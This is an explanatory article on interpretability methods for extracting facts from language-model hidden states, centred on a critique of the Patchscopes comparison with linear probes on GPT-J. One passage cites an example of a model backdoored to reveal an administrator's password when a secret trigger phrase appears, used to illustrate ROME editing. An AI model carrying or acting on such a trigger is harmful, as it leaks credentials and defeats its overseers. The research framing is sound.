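# Extracting facts from a language model's hidden states by patching them into relational prompts

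## Facts, hidden states and patching

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one word or part of a word at a time. As it processes the text, it computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for each of these pieces. Interpretability research studies how these networks work inside, including what information hidden states carry. One method is to copy a hidden state from the model's processing of one text into its processing of another and see what the model writes next.

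*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to test whether a country's capital can be extracted from the country's hidden state. A researcher runs a model on a sentence that mentions France and saves the hidden state for that word from somewhere in the middle of the network. She then runs the model on the unfinished sentence "The capital of x is" and replaces the hidden state at x with the saved one. If the model then writes "Paris", that is evidence that the capital can be extracted from the saved state.

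An answer of "Paris" has several possible explanations. The saved vector may already have contained the name of the capital, so the rest of the network only had to put it into words. Or the vector may have identified only France, and the rest of the network then looked up the capital, much as it would have if the prompt had contained the word "France". Ghandeharioun and colleagues grant that their method cannot rule out the second explanation, because the computation after the insertion can add information, but they guarantee that nothing from the original sentence except the vector enters that computation. "Paris" may also simply be a likely word after "The capital of", whatever vector the researcher inserts. Telling these explanations apart takes some knowledge of what happens inside the network.

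### How a model computes the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older models that appear often in work on factual knowledge, have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Common words tend to be single tokens, while rarer names are split into several. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea".

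The model replaces each token with a starting vector, its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the version of GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues studied and 28 in GPT-J. Each layer keeps the vector it receives and adds two updates to it:

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state of the $i$-th token after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the update from attention, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the update from the feed-forward block (also called the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP). A hidden state is therefore the sum of the embedding and everything the layers so far have added at that position. This is why it makes sense to extract a single vector and study what information it contains.

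Attention moves information between positions. For each token, the model computes how much weight to give to every token that it may draw on, and adds a weighted mixture of vectors computed from those tokens' hidden states. Several attention heads do this side by side in every layer, each with weights of its own. Leaving out some normalisation, the update is

$$a_i^{\ell} = \sum_{j} \sum_{t \le i} A^{j}_{i,t}\, W^{j} h_t^{\ell-1}$$

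where $A^{j}_{i,t}$ is the weight that head $j$ gives to token $t$ when it updates token $i$, and $W^{j}$ is a matrix that the head learned in training. The condition $t \le i$ matters a good deal for what follows: a token can draw on itself and on earlier tokens, never on later ones.

The MLP block transforms one position at a time, without access to neighbouring tokens. It expands the vector into more dimensions, applies a simple nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to the original size. Whatever it adds at the position of "France" must come from the vector already there and from the block's own weights, the numbers that training set and that stay the same for every text. For this reason many researchers treat MLP blocks as a kind of memory, in which an incoming vector matches a stored pattern and the block adds whatever goes with that pattern. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026),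 in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, accept a rough division of labour in which attention routes and combines information and MLPs often retrieve facts. A model's use of facts stored in its weights to compute an attribute from a subject is usually called recall.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the last position by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model chooses a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. So in "The capital of France is", the model predicts the answer at the position of "is", and any information about France that it uses has to reach that position through attention.

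### Facts as triples

Work on factual knowledge treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and attribute, such as (France, capital of, Paris). Some papers, including *Patchscopes*, call the attribute the object. To test whether a model has a fact, researchers write a prompt that gives the subject and relation and stops just before the attribute. Geva and colleagues use "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple". Researchers commonly keep only the facts that the model completes correctly, since failing to extract an attribute the model never learned would reveal nothing about its hidden states. The standard for correctness can be loose. Geva and colleagues check only the next token, so "Wash" can count as "Washington".

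Many subjects span several tokens, so the experimenter has to choose which token's hidden state represents the name. The usual choice is the last token. Each state depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so the last token is the only one in the name whose state can combine all the others. The state at "United", for example, is the same whether the next token is "States", "Kingdom" or "Airlines". For the subject "United States", Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore take the state at "States".

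### Patching, probes and the logit lens

Inserting the state for "France" into a new sentence is a special case of activation patching, in which a researcher copies a state from one run of a model into another run and watches the output. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) describes the standard form, which takes three runs. The clean run processes the original prompt. In the corrupted run the researcher spoils part of the input, so that the model loses its grip on the answer. The patched run repeats the corrupted one with a single hidden state restored from the clean run. If $p_{\text{patched}}$ and $p_{\text{corrupted}}$ are the probabilities of the original answer in those two runs, the indirect effect of the restored state is

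$$p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Repeating the patched run for every layer and token gives a grid of effects. Causal tracing, the best-known use of this method on facts, corrupts the subject's name and then identifies which hidden states restore the model's prediction of the attribute.

The two runs can also process different texts. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), the model reasons step by step about a question in one run and answers it directly in the other. The experimenters copy a state from the reasoning run into the last position of the direct run. The layers above that point process the copied state, and the model then generates its answer. The "France" test works the same way but has a different purpose. Researchers have mostly used patching to show which states matter to an output the model would have produced anyway,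 whereas in *Patchscopes* the researcher writes the second text to draw a particular piece of information out of the state.

Patching results depend on seemingly minor choices of method. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that changing how the input is corrupted or how the output is measured can lead to a different interpretation. It also suggests that some corruption methods may push the model into internal states that ordinary text would not produce. Barez and colleagues raise a similar concern about the "France" kind of test. The model never trained on sentences with a foreign vector in the middle and may distort or lose part of the information in that vector, so a failed extraction is weak evidence that the information was absent.

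An older tool is the linear probe, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced. A researcher collects hidden states for many inputs whose label she knows, fits a simple linear function that predicts the label from the state, and tests it on inputs that she held back. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, did this with geography. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the Llama-2 models, saved the state at the last token of each name, and fitted probes for latitude and longitude. In the largest model, at 60% of its depth, the probe accounted for 91% of the variance in the coordinates of places it had not seen. For places within New York City the figure was only 36%. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. (The last token did not win everywhere: for newspaper headlines,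 a full stop placed after the headline gave better results.)

A probe's success is hard to interpret because the probe learns from labels. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that if a hidden state recorded only which country a place is in, the probe could learn from the training labels where each country lies and still produce a respectable map, with the geography stored in the probe rather than in the hidden state. To test for this, they held out whole countries during training. On an error measure where random guessing scores 0.5, the largest model's error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, still far better than chance. The probe tended to put places in an unseen country in the right direction but not at the right spot. They took this as weak evidence that the model represents space while the probe memorises the conversion into human coordinates.

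Barez and colleagues describe the common safeguard of training the same probe on random labels and seeing how much better it does on the real ones. This doesn't address the criticism, listed in Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), that a probe finds only a correlation. A state may carry information that no later layer uses.

The logit lens needs no training at all. It takes a hidden state from an intermediate layer and applies the model's own final step to it, as though the remaining layers did not exist:

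$$p^{\ell} = \operatorname{softmax}(W_U h^{\ell})$$

Geva and colleagues applied this to the last token of "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2. The highest-scoring tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron", "comics", "armor" and "Stark", along with less helpful ones such as "3" and "2020". In the middle and upper layers, the subject's last token produced far more related words than its first token, the token after the subject or the end of the prompt. This comparison supports reading names at their last token better than the argument from word order alone does.

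But the lens relies on middle layers storing information in the format that the final step expects, and in some models they plainly don't. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo, the lens was biased toward some words, relative to the model's real output, by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Two Pythia models, one with about 160 million weights and the other with about 12 billion, differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. The paper's tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer and removes most of these errors.

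Even so, both lenses estimate the next word. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that the top predictions at early layers are mostly very frequent tokens, which later layers replace with rarer words that fit the context. So an early state may contain plenty of information about France even if "Paris" is missing from the lens's output. The lens also shows single tokens, which is awkward for an attribute like "New York City". Applied to the state for "France", it returns whatever words score highest, and the researcher cannot use it to request a specific attribute such as the capital or the currency. A probe can be trained to predict the capital, but it needs a labelled training set and a fixed list of possible answers. The prompt "The capital of x is" states the relation in ordinary words and needs neither.

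### Why the layer matters

Researchers usually run these tests at every layer to find where in the network a fact becomes available. If an attribute can be extracted from the subject's state after layer 10 but not after layer 3, the updates in between may have added it, or at least made the subject recognisable.

Locating a fact helps less with editing it than the design of some editing methods suggests. ROME and MEMIT change only the weight matrices that causal tracing identifies as storing a fact, in the hope of leaving everything else alone. Barez and colleagues illustrate ROME with a model that reveals an administrator's password whenever a secret trigger phrase appears. The editor finds the MLP block most responsible for the password and alters its weights so that the model ends its reply instead. However, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that causal tracing is a poor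 guide to which layer to edit. The paper's explanation is that tracing shows where information about a fact travels during a run, which is a separate question from where best to change the weights. Tracing did help to single out the last subject token, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token.

Researchers also want to inspect what information a model has without relying only on its output, for instance to check whether it has information that it does not use in its answers. Inspection requires weaker evidence than editing does. A researcher who gets "Paris" out of the state for "France" has learned something about the model even if the later layers helped produce the word, provided that it did not come from the prompt alone. An editor who wants the model to name a different capital has to know which weights produced "Paris".

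## How the extraction works and how it was first tested

To extract "Paris" from a model's hidden state for "France", a researcher has to choose which sentence to take the state from, which prompt to insert it into, and which layers to use for each step. Ghandeharioun and colleagues put these choices into one framework and call each combination a Patchscope. They also ran the first test of the method on facts, comparing it with trained probes on one model, GPT-J.

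### The settings

Four things identify the hidden state that a researcher wants to inspect: the source prompt $S$, the position $i$ of a token in that prompt, the source model $\mathcal{M}$ and the source layer $\ell$. Five settings then determine how she decodes it. They are the target prompt $T$, the target position $i^*$ (the token whose state she overwrites), a mapping function $f$, the reading model $\mathcal{M}^*$ and the target layer $\ell^*$. The patch itself is one replacement:

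$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

The bar marks a hidden state from the run on the target prompt. The reading model processes $T$ as usual up to layer $\ell^*$, the researcher replaces the hidden state at position $i^*$ with the new vector, and the remaining layers run on the result.

The mapping function $f$ is needed mainly when the source model and the reading model differ. Their hidden states may have different lengths or store the same information in different formats, and $f$ then converts one kind of vector into the other. In the test on facts, GPT-J is both the source model and the reading model, and $f$ is the identity function, which copies the vector unchanged.

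Several older methods are special cases of this scheme, and it helps to see which setting each of them varies.

| Setting | In the test on facts | In another method |
|---|---|---|
| Target prompt $T$ | A relation in words, then "x" | The source prompt with noise added (causal tracing) |
| Target position $i^*$ | The last token, "x" | The same position as in the source prompt (causal tracing) |
| Mapping function $f$ | Identity | A trained correction for each layer (tuned lens) |
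| Reading model $\mathcal{M}^*$ | GPT-J, the source model itself | A larger model of the same family |
| Target layer $\ell^*$ | Every layer in turn | The last layer (logit lens) |

The logit lens shows why the target layer matters. It amounts to inserting the vector after the last layer, where only the unembedding step remains, so the words of the target prompt cannot affect the next token. A relational template needs some layers above the patch, because the relation can reach the patched position only through attention in those layers. A low target layer gives the relation the best chance of taking effect, but because those layers contain MLP blocks, it also gives the model the most opportunity to supply the attribute from its own weights.

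### "The largest city in x"

The paper's main example is extracting the largest city of the United States. The subject, "United States", takes up two tokens, so the method copies the hidden state at the second, "States". Suppose the source layer is 8 and the target layer is 5.

1. The researcher runs GPT-J on a passage that mentions the United States and saves the state at "States" after layer 8.
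2. She starts a new run on the prompt "The largest city in x". After layer 5, the state at "x" reflects the letter itself and whatever the first five layers have brought over from the four words before it.
3. She overwrites that state with the saved vector. Everything the model had computed at "x" is lost, including anything it had already gathered there from the phrase "largest city".
4. Layers 6 to 28 run as normal. In each of them, attention at this position can draw on "The", "largest", "city" and "in", so the relation can now combine with the information about the United States.
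5. The model turns the final state at "x" into a next token, appends it, and continues until it has written 20 tokens. The extraction counts as a success if "New York City" appears among them.

This template ends with the placeholder, so the model predicts the next word from the patched position itself. In "The capital of x is", by contrast, the answer forms at "is". The word after the placeholder may not be the answer, since a fluent continuation could begin with "is" or a comma, so Ghandeharioun and colleagues allow 20 tokens.

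The allowance has a side effect, which the paper calls placeholder contamination. The patch changes the state at "x" only from the target layer upward. When the model generates its second and third tokens, the lower layers still contain the ordinary state of the letter "x" at that position, and this interferes with the output. If the patch comes after layer 28, the extreme case, only the first generated token depends directly on the inserted vector. Every later token depends on the visible text alone, so if the first word is "is", the model has to finish the sentence "The largest city in x is" with no further access to the inserted state for the United States.

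Other relations need only a different template. To read the currency from the same state, Ghandeharioun and colleagues use "The official currency of x". In *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (2024), an interactive walk-through of the method, Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues take the state for Spain and check whether the output contains "Madrid". The template is zero-shot, meaning it contains no worked examples of the relation, so the paper calls this configuration the zero-shot feature extraction Patchscope.

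### The test on GPT-J

The facts came from *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023), which includes 47 relations assembled by hand. Each relation has pairs of subjects and attributes and a prompt template that states the relation. Some relations are factual, such as who runs a company, and others are common sense, such as what colour a fruit is on the inside. Ghandeharioun and colleagues began with 25 factual and 8 commonsense relations and ran GPT-J on each template with the subject's real name in place of the "x". They kept a fact only if the attribute appeared in the next 20 tokens.

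The filter removes many examples. In Hernandez and colleagues' own experiments, GPT-J correctly completed 4,652 of 9,696 factual examples and 219 of 374 commonsense ones. Because GPT-J completes every remaining fact correctly when given the name, a method that lost no information would score 100%.

For each remaining fact, Ghandeharioun and colleagues sampled five passages that mention the subject from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, and cut each one to a window of random length, at most 20 tokens. Using these windows as source prompts is more realistic than running the model on the bare name, because the vector comes from a sentence about something else. However, attention can carry information from earlier words into the subject's last token. If a passage reads "Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft", the state at "Microsoft" may contain the answer only because the name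 came just before it. Such cases should be uncommon in windows this short for most relations, though perhaps less so for chief executives, whose names often appear next to their companies'.

Dropping every relation with fewer than 15 examples left 12 relations, 5 commonsense and 7 factual, with 1,453 datapoints in total. Six of these relations have fewer than 40 datapoints each, so together they account for at most 234 of the total, but every relation counts equally in the comparison.

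The researchers compared the method with a logistic-regression probe, a linear classifier that gives each possible answer a probability. They trained a separate probe for each layer on the same subject states. They used three-fold cross-validation, splitting the examples into three parts, training on two, testing on the third, and rotating until each part had served as the test set. The probe can only give answers that appear as attributes in its training data.

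The two methods have different scoring rules. A probe's prediction is correct if the right answer has the highest probability. Patching is correct if the attribute appears in the generated text for at least one target layer. For source layer $\ell$ and $N$ examples, the extraction accuracy is

$$\text{acc}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_{\ell^*} \; \mathbf{1}\!\left[\,\text{attribute}_n \text{ appears in the 20 tokens for } (\ell, \ell^*)\,\right]$$

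where the bracket equals 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The paper then averages over all source layers. The figures below are therefore averages that include weak layers, and the best layer for a relation does better.

| Relation | Probe | Patching |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit, inside colour | 37.4% | 38.0% |
| Fruit, outside colour | 35.5% | 71.0% |
| Object superclass | 65.6% | 54.8% |
| Substance phase | 73.8% | 91.9% |
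| Task done by tool | 10.1% | 48.1% |
| Company CEO | 5.0% | 47.8% |
| Country currency | 17.7% | 51.0% |
| Food from country | 5.1% | 63.8% |
| Player's position in sport | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| Player's professional sport | 53.8% | 46.3% |
| Product by company | 58.9% | 63.2% |
| Star constellation | 17.5% | 18.4% |

Ghandeharioun and colleagues report that patching does significantly better than the probe on six relations: outside colour, substance phase, task done by tool, company CEO, currency and food. The probe does significantly better on one, object superclass (the broader category an object belongs to). The paper treats the two methods as comparable on the other five. The unweighted average across the 12 relations is 55.5% for patching and 38.0% for the probe. The results also vary considerably with the source layer. For company CEO, the standard deviation across layers is 13.9 points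 with patching and 2.6 with the probe. Hussein and colleagues report that patching did better in early layers on seven of the eight relations they display, while the probe did better in some later layers on four.

The two columns differ in several respects in what they measure, so this result may be less impressive than it first appears for a method with no training.

### Twenty-eight attempts against one

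GPT-J has 28 layers, so patching has 28 chances to produce the attribute from each saved state, and one success is enough. The probe has a single chance. Small probabilities add up quickly under such a rule. Suppose an inserted vector contained no useful information and the attribute still turned up in 3% of continuations. If the 28 attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

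$$1 - (1 - 0.03)^{28} \approx 0.57$$

A method with a 3% chance of being right on each attempt would score about 57%, which is above patching's average across the 12 relations. With a 1% chance, it would score about 25%.

This calculation overstates the effect because the attempts are not independent. Inserting the same vector after layer 10 instead of layer 9 changes only one layer of processing, so the two continuations will often be the same or nearly so. If all 28 attempts always succeeded or failed together, the score would stay at 3%. The true inflation is between these two cases and depends on how much the continuations differ across target layers.

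Whether luck could explain the result also depends on the relation. For company CEO, luck is an unlikely explanation. Given an uninformative vector, GPT-J might write the name of some famous executive, but that name would be right for only a few companies. To reach 47.8% by independent chance, each attempt would need to succeed about 2.3% of the time, and GPT-J surely names most companies' executives far less often than that when nothing in the run points to the company.

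The score for substance phase may be inflated. The answers are presumably solid, liquid and gas, and 20 tokens are enough to mention more than one of them. A continuation that said a substance could be a solid or a liquid would count as correct for either. The 91.9% for this relation, the highest in the table, is also suspiciously steady across source layers, with a standard deviation of only 1.7 points. If the score depended heavily on the information in the vector, it would probably change more as that information changed from layer to layer. Measuring how much of the score comes from the template would require a control that inserts an unrelated subject's vector.

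Even for relations with rare answers, the scoring rule uses the right answer to pick the successful target layer for each fact, which a researcher in practice could not do. Someone who did not know a country's largest city would have 28 continuations, perhaps naming several cities, and no way to tell which was correct. The accuracy measures how often the right attribute appears in at least one of those continuations. A fair comparison with the probe would instead measure how often a single target layer, chosen in advance, gives the correct answer.

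A researcher could easily get that figure by picking the best target layer on some facts and testing it on the rest, or by using the same layer for source and target. Hussein and colleagues recommend the second approach as a starting point when the source model and reading model are the same. Ghandeharioun and colleagues chart success for each pair of source and target layers, and find the highest rates when both are early or in the middle of the network, but their comparison with the probe uses the more generous rule.

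### What a probe cannot answer

Like the scoring, the choice of relations and the amount of data put the probe at a disadvantage. A probe can only choose among labels in its training data. For example, no two countries in a typical list share a capital, so if Spain is in the test fold, "Madrid" is not among the training labels, and the probe will get Spain wrong whatever Spain's hidden state contains.

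The paper's appendix covers seven relations beyond the original 12. On capitals, the probe scores exactly 0% at every layer, while patching scores 61.6%. The probe also scores exactly 0% on the other six. Ghandeharioun and colleagues attribute these scores to a shortage of examples. That is probably part of the reason, but a badly trained probe would normally get some answers right. A score of exactly zero at every layer is better explained by the correct answers being missing from the training labels.

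The same limitation probably affects several relations in the main comparison. Most chief executives run one company, so their names will rarely occur in both the training and the test folds. The probe's 5.0% accuracy on this relation may come from people who run more than one company, or from passages about the same company that fell into different folds. Currencies are somewhat easier because many countries share the euro. The probe does best on relations like a player's position, where a short list of answers recurs across many subjects. Fruit colours are an exception, since they also recur but the probe trails by 35.5% to 71.0% on outside colour.

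The linear probe also has little training data. For the country currency relation, Ghandeharioun and colleagues report 83 source prompts and 14 possible answers, which leaves about 55 prompts for training in each round. Each hidden state in GPT-J is a list of 4,096 numbers, according to EleutherAI, which released the model, so a linear probe with 14 answers has more than 57,000 weights to fit to those 55 examples. For the task done by a tool, they report 54 source prompts and 12 answers, which leaves about 36 prompts for training. The probe's 10.1% accuracy on that relation is barely better than the 8.3% expected from guessing at random among the 12 answers.

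There is a more interesting explanation of the low scores, which is that a linear classifier is the wrong kind of tool for some facts. Hernandez and colleagues give some evidence for this. They approximated the model's whole computation, from the subject's hidden state to the final state that yields the answer, by a single linear function for each relation, plus a constant:

$$\text{LRE}(s) = \beta W_r s + b_r$$

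Here $s$ is the subject's state, and $W_r$ and $b_r$ describe how the final state responds to changes in $s$, averaged over eight example facts. These averages tend to underestimate the size of the response, and the factor $\beta$ corrects for this. The model's unembedding turns the result into a word, so this function, unlike a probe, can produce attributes that were not among the eight examples.

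The function matched the model's own prediction more than 60% of the time for almost half of the relations. It fitted others poorly, including "company CEO" and "task done by tool", even though it did not choose from a closed list of answers as the probe did. The probe's scores on these two relations, 5.0% and 10.1%, are among its lowest. Patching can use information that no linear function can read, because the inserted vector passes through all the remaining layers, including their MLP blocks. Ghandeharioun and colleagues count this as one of patching's advantages.

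So the gap of more than 40 points on company CEO has at least three possible causes: missing labels, too few examples and a relation that is not linear. The experiment cannot show how much each contributes. The linear function from Hernandez and colleagues would have been a more informative baseline, since it has an open vocabulary, like patching, and needs only a handful of examples.

### Layers as the sample

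Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested significance only across source layers. For each relation, they calculated both methods' accuracy at every layer and ran a paired t-test on the two lists, which compares the average difference with how much the difference varies from layer to layer. Because they ran one test for each of 12 relations, they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 12, which gives about 0.004. The six advantages for patching all have p-values below 0.00001.

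The appendix describes these tests as covering the layers of a 40-layer model, but GPT-J has 28. The printed statistics can be used to check the number of layers, because the p-value depends on the size of $t$ and the number of pairs, one per layer. For a player's professional sport, the appendix gives $t = -2.020$ and $p = 0.054$. That $t$ would give a p-value of about 0.050 with 40 layers, 0.053 with 28, and 0.054 with 27. The other printed values of $t$ and $p$ also fit about 27 layers.

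So the tests appear to have used the right model, apart from one possibly missing layer, and the 40 looks like a mistake in the text. It may come from another experiment in the same project, since Hussein and colleagues mention a 40-layer model when they describe how entity names such as "Diana, Princess of Wales" become recognisable to a model.

The appendix has other small errors like this. For star constellation, the t-statistic is negative, which would mean the probe did better, but patching has the higher average. For object superclass, the main text gives 65.6% and 54.8%, while the appendix gives 68.9% and 55.7%. None of these errors changes which method does better on the six relations where patching has a large lead.

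Treating layers as the sample is a more serious weakness. A t-test assumes independent observations, but each layer only adds an update to the vector it receives, so accuracy at layer 12 will be close to accuracy at layer 11. Twenty-seven neighbouring layers therefore contain much less information than 27 independent measurements, and the true p-values should be larger than the printed ones. The test also addresses only whether two methods differ on average across GPT-J's layers for this particular set of facts. A reader would want to know whether the methods also differ on new companies or other countries, and the uncertainty about that depends on how many facts were tested.

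That uncertainty is large for the smaller relations. With 39 datapoints and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, and it is larger in practice because up to five datapoints share a subject. Repeatedly resampling whole subjects, for example companies, and recomputing the gap would give a more realistic range. The 43-point lead on company CEO would very likely remain. The leads of less than 5 points on product by company and star constellation are already insignificant under the paper's own test.

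### Where no probe is possible

The appendix tests seven additional relations, and patching's results on several of them support the method independently of its margin over the probe, which scores zero on all seven. Patching does well at extracting a country's largest city (67.8% accuracy), the task that a person in a given job performs (63.0%) and a country's capital (61.6%). It is weaker on a superhero's archnemesis (41.7%), the person behind a superhero (28.3%) and someone's father (25.3%), and it is poor on work locations (13.6%).

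These scores follow the generous any-layer rule, so they are upper limits on what a single target layer would yield. But with capitals and largest cities, as with chief executives, each answer is right for only one subject or a few, so a continuation that ignored the inserted vector could not be right for many subjects. Patching's success is therefore hardest to explain by chance on the same relations where the comparison with the probe is least fair.

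For relations like these, patching still has practical advantages over a probe because it needs no training and no list of possible answers. A researcher can use it on a single subject, even when a relation has too few known examples to fit a classifier. The main drawbacks are that trying every combination of layers in GPT-J requires generating 784 continuations for each source prompt, and that the researcher must then decide which of them to trust.

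The test also doesn't compare patching with prompts that give the subject's name in plain text, which would score 100% on this dataset because of how the facts were filtered. Later studies compared patching with text-only baselines and with trained decoders. All the test's figures come from one model with six billion weights, and 14 of the original 33 relations appear in neither set of results.

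## What it means for a hidden state to contain an attribute

The claim that the hidden state for "France" contains the country's capital could mean any of four things. If a researcher patches that state into a prompt and the model writes "Paris", the result is good evidence for only two of them.

| Claim | What it means for "France" and "Paris" | Does a successful patch support it? |
|---|---|---|
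| Identification | The state distinguishes France from other countries | Yes, as far as the answers differ between countries |
| Linear readability | One fixed linear function, the same for every country, turns the state into "Paris" | No |
| Computability | The layers above the patch can produce "Paris" from the state once a prompt states the relation | Yes, directly |
| Use | The model drew on the capital when it processed the source sentence | No |

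One of these claims can be true without the others. A linear function might recover the continent from a state that doesn't distinguish France from Spain. A state that identifies France might still not yield "Paris" if the researcher inserted it so late that few layers remained to look up the capital. And if the source sentence was about French wine, the model may never have needed the capital, even if it would be easy to read from the state.

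A useful definition of "contain" has to consider how much computation remains between the vector and the answer, and which part of the model does it. The definition from information theory is simpler but too broad to be useful here. A country has one capital, so any vector that identifies France leaves no uncertainty about the capital for someone who knows geography. By that definition, the printed word "France" also contains "Paris", the currency, and the length of the Loire.

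### The inference from a patch

Let $G$ stand for everything the reading model does after the patch. The answer depends on the inserted vector $h$, the target prompt $T$ and the model's weights $\theta$:

$$\text{answer} = G(h, T; \theta)$$

The argument that a correct answer reveals something about $h$ has three premises.

1. The source sentence reaches the target run only through $h$. The procedure guarantees this, because the reading model processes a new text.
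2. The target prompt does not name the subject. "The capital of x is" mentions no country.
3. "Paris" is not the answer that the prompt would produce whatever vector stood at "x". The procedure does not guarantee this, so the researcher has to check it, for instance by inserting the states for Spain and Japan and seeing whether the answer changes.

If all three conditions hold, the state and the weights together determined the attribute. The prompt and the weights are the same for France and Spain, so if the answer changes from "Paris" to "Madrid", the difference must come from the patched vectors. Patching therefore supports identification, but only between subjects whose answers differ. "The official currency of x" should yield the euro for both countries, so a correct answer to that prompt cannot show that the state distinguishes France from Spain.

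To conclude that the model had already computed "Paris" by the source layer, a researcher must also assume that the layers above the patch do not supply the fact themselves. The procedure does not guarantee this, since those layers have the same weights that produce "Paris" when someone types the question. A patch can even give the vector more processing than it would have had in the source run. For example, a state taken after layer 8 of GPT-J and inserted after layer 5 passes through 23 layers, including layers 6, 7 and 8 for a second time, instead of the 20 that remained in the source run.

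Ghandeharioun and colleagues write that their success in extracting attributes from early layers "does not mean the attribute is *explicitly* encoded in a representation". They claim only that the hidden state carries enough information for the model's own computation to extract the attribute without the original context.

### Typing the name

An extreme case shows the gap between computability and recall. Suppose the researcher saves the vector for "France" before the first layer has run, when it is only the token's embedding, and inserts it at "x" in "The capital of x is", also before the first layer. The target run is now the same as if she had typed "The capital of France is". (In GPT-2 the match is only close, because the model adds a position vector to each token's embedding and the copy keeps its old one.) The model will answer "Paris" if it would complete the typed prompt that way.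 The source run contributed nothing to this answer, since none of its layers had processed the vector.

The test on GPT-J kept only facts that the model completes when it reads the subject's name, so this patch should succeed for every single-token subject in the test. Ghandeharioun and colleagues started at layer 1, one layer later. A high score at that layer for single-token subjects would be unsurprising and weak evidence about where the model recalls facts.

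When a name has several tokens, the embedding of its last token may not identify what the name refers to. For "United States", the method reads the hidden state at "States", whose embedding is the same in "Gulf States" and "Baltic States". A model might guess the United States from that embedding because it is the most common case, but the state identifies the country only after attention has brought in information from "United". Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna, a chat model with 13 billion weights, and inserted it into a prompt that asks for a description. States from layers 1 and 2 produced a description of a country in the United Kingdom, states from layers 4 and 5 produced a description of a royal title, and only at layer 6 did the model describe Diana. If a fact about Diana becomes extractable at layer 6, the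 source run must have contributed something by then, but it may only have combined the tokens of her name.

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, trained a special vector that prompts a model to write out a whole name from the hidden state of the name's last token. They used names of people, places and organisations from a standard collection of news text. The best models recovered up to 65% of names exactly. "France" was much easier than "Mandelbrot", which ends in the uninformative piece "t". When they replaced the names with random three-token sequences, the best model recovered only 9%, so the ability seems specific to names.

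From the last token's embedding alone, before any layer had run, the model Phi-2 recovered 33% of the names. Only about 13% of the names are single tokens, so many of these successes must come from longer names that the model can infer from their last token. The typed-name problem therefore also affects some multi-token subjects. Recovering a name depends on the weights too, just as recovering a capital does. Morand and colleagues found that a name's frequency in training text mattered more than its length.

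### Linear relational embeddings

A linear function is a stricter test than patching because it cannot perform the many nonlinear steps of the remaining layers. For each relation, Hernandez and colleagues derived a linear function $\beta W_r s + b_r$ from the model itself, which they called a linear relational embedding.

Let $s$ be the hidden state at the subject's last token, and let $c$ be a text that states the relation. The layers above $s$ turn it into the final hidden state from which the model predicts the attribute. Call this computation $F(s, c)$. Near a known example $s_0$, such as the state for France, calculus gives the approximation

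$$F(s, c) \approx F(s_0, c) + J\,(s - s_0), \qquad J = \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\Big|_{s_0}$$

The matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, describes how each number in the final state would change in response to a small change in each number in $s$. Expanding the right-hand side gives $Js + b$, with $b = F(s_0, c) - J s_0$. Hernandez and colleagues calculated $J$ and $b$ for each of their eight examples, with the other seven facts in the prompt, and averaged them to get $W_r$ and $b_r$.

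The correction factor $\beta$ is needed because transformers rescale vectors between steps, so the derivative predicts the direction of a change better than its size. For capitals, the true change in the final state between two countries was about 4.2 times what $W_r$ predicted. The GPT-J experiments used a $\beta$ of 2.25 for all relations.

They then measured faithfulness, which is the share of new subjects for which the function and the full model give the highest score to the same token:

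$$\arg\max_t D(\beta W_r s + b_r)_t = \arg\max_t D(F(s, c))_t$$

Here $D$ is the model's final step from a hidden state to token scores. Faithfulness measures how often the function and the model agree on the first token of the answer. With $\beta = 0$ the function ignores the subject and always returns the same answer, yet it still matched GPT-J on 17% of subjects, averaged over relations, compared with 59% at $\beta = 2.25$. So a good default answer can raise faithfulness, just as it can raise extraction accuracy.

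Processing in the early layers affects whether an attribute can be read linearly from a hidden state, but it may not affect whether patching can extract it. When Hernandez and colleagues applied their linear function to the subject's embedding, faithfulness was far lower than with a state from the middle of the network. Patching the embedding, however, succeeds automatically for one-token subjects. The comparison is imperfect because the last token's embedding does not identify many of the longer names.

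Reading out "Paris" with a linear map does not quite prove that "Paris" was in the hidden state, because a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can hold a small table of countries and capitals. Testing on new subjects would rule this out if the matrix were derived only from eight answers, but it is derived from the model's upper layers, which may also encode the other capitals.

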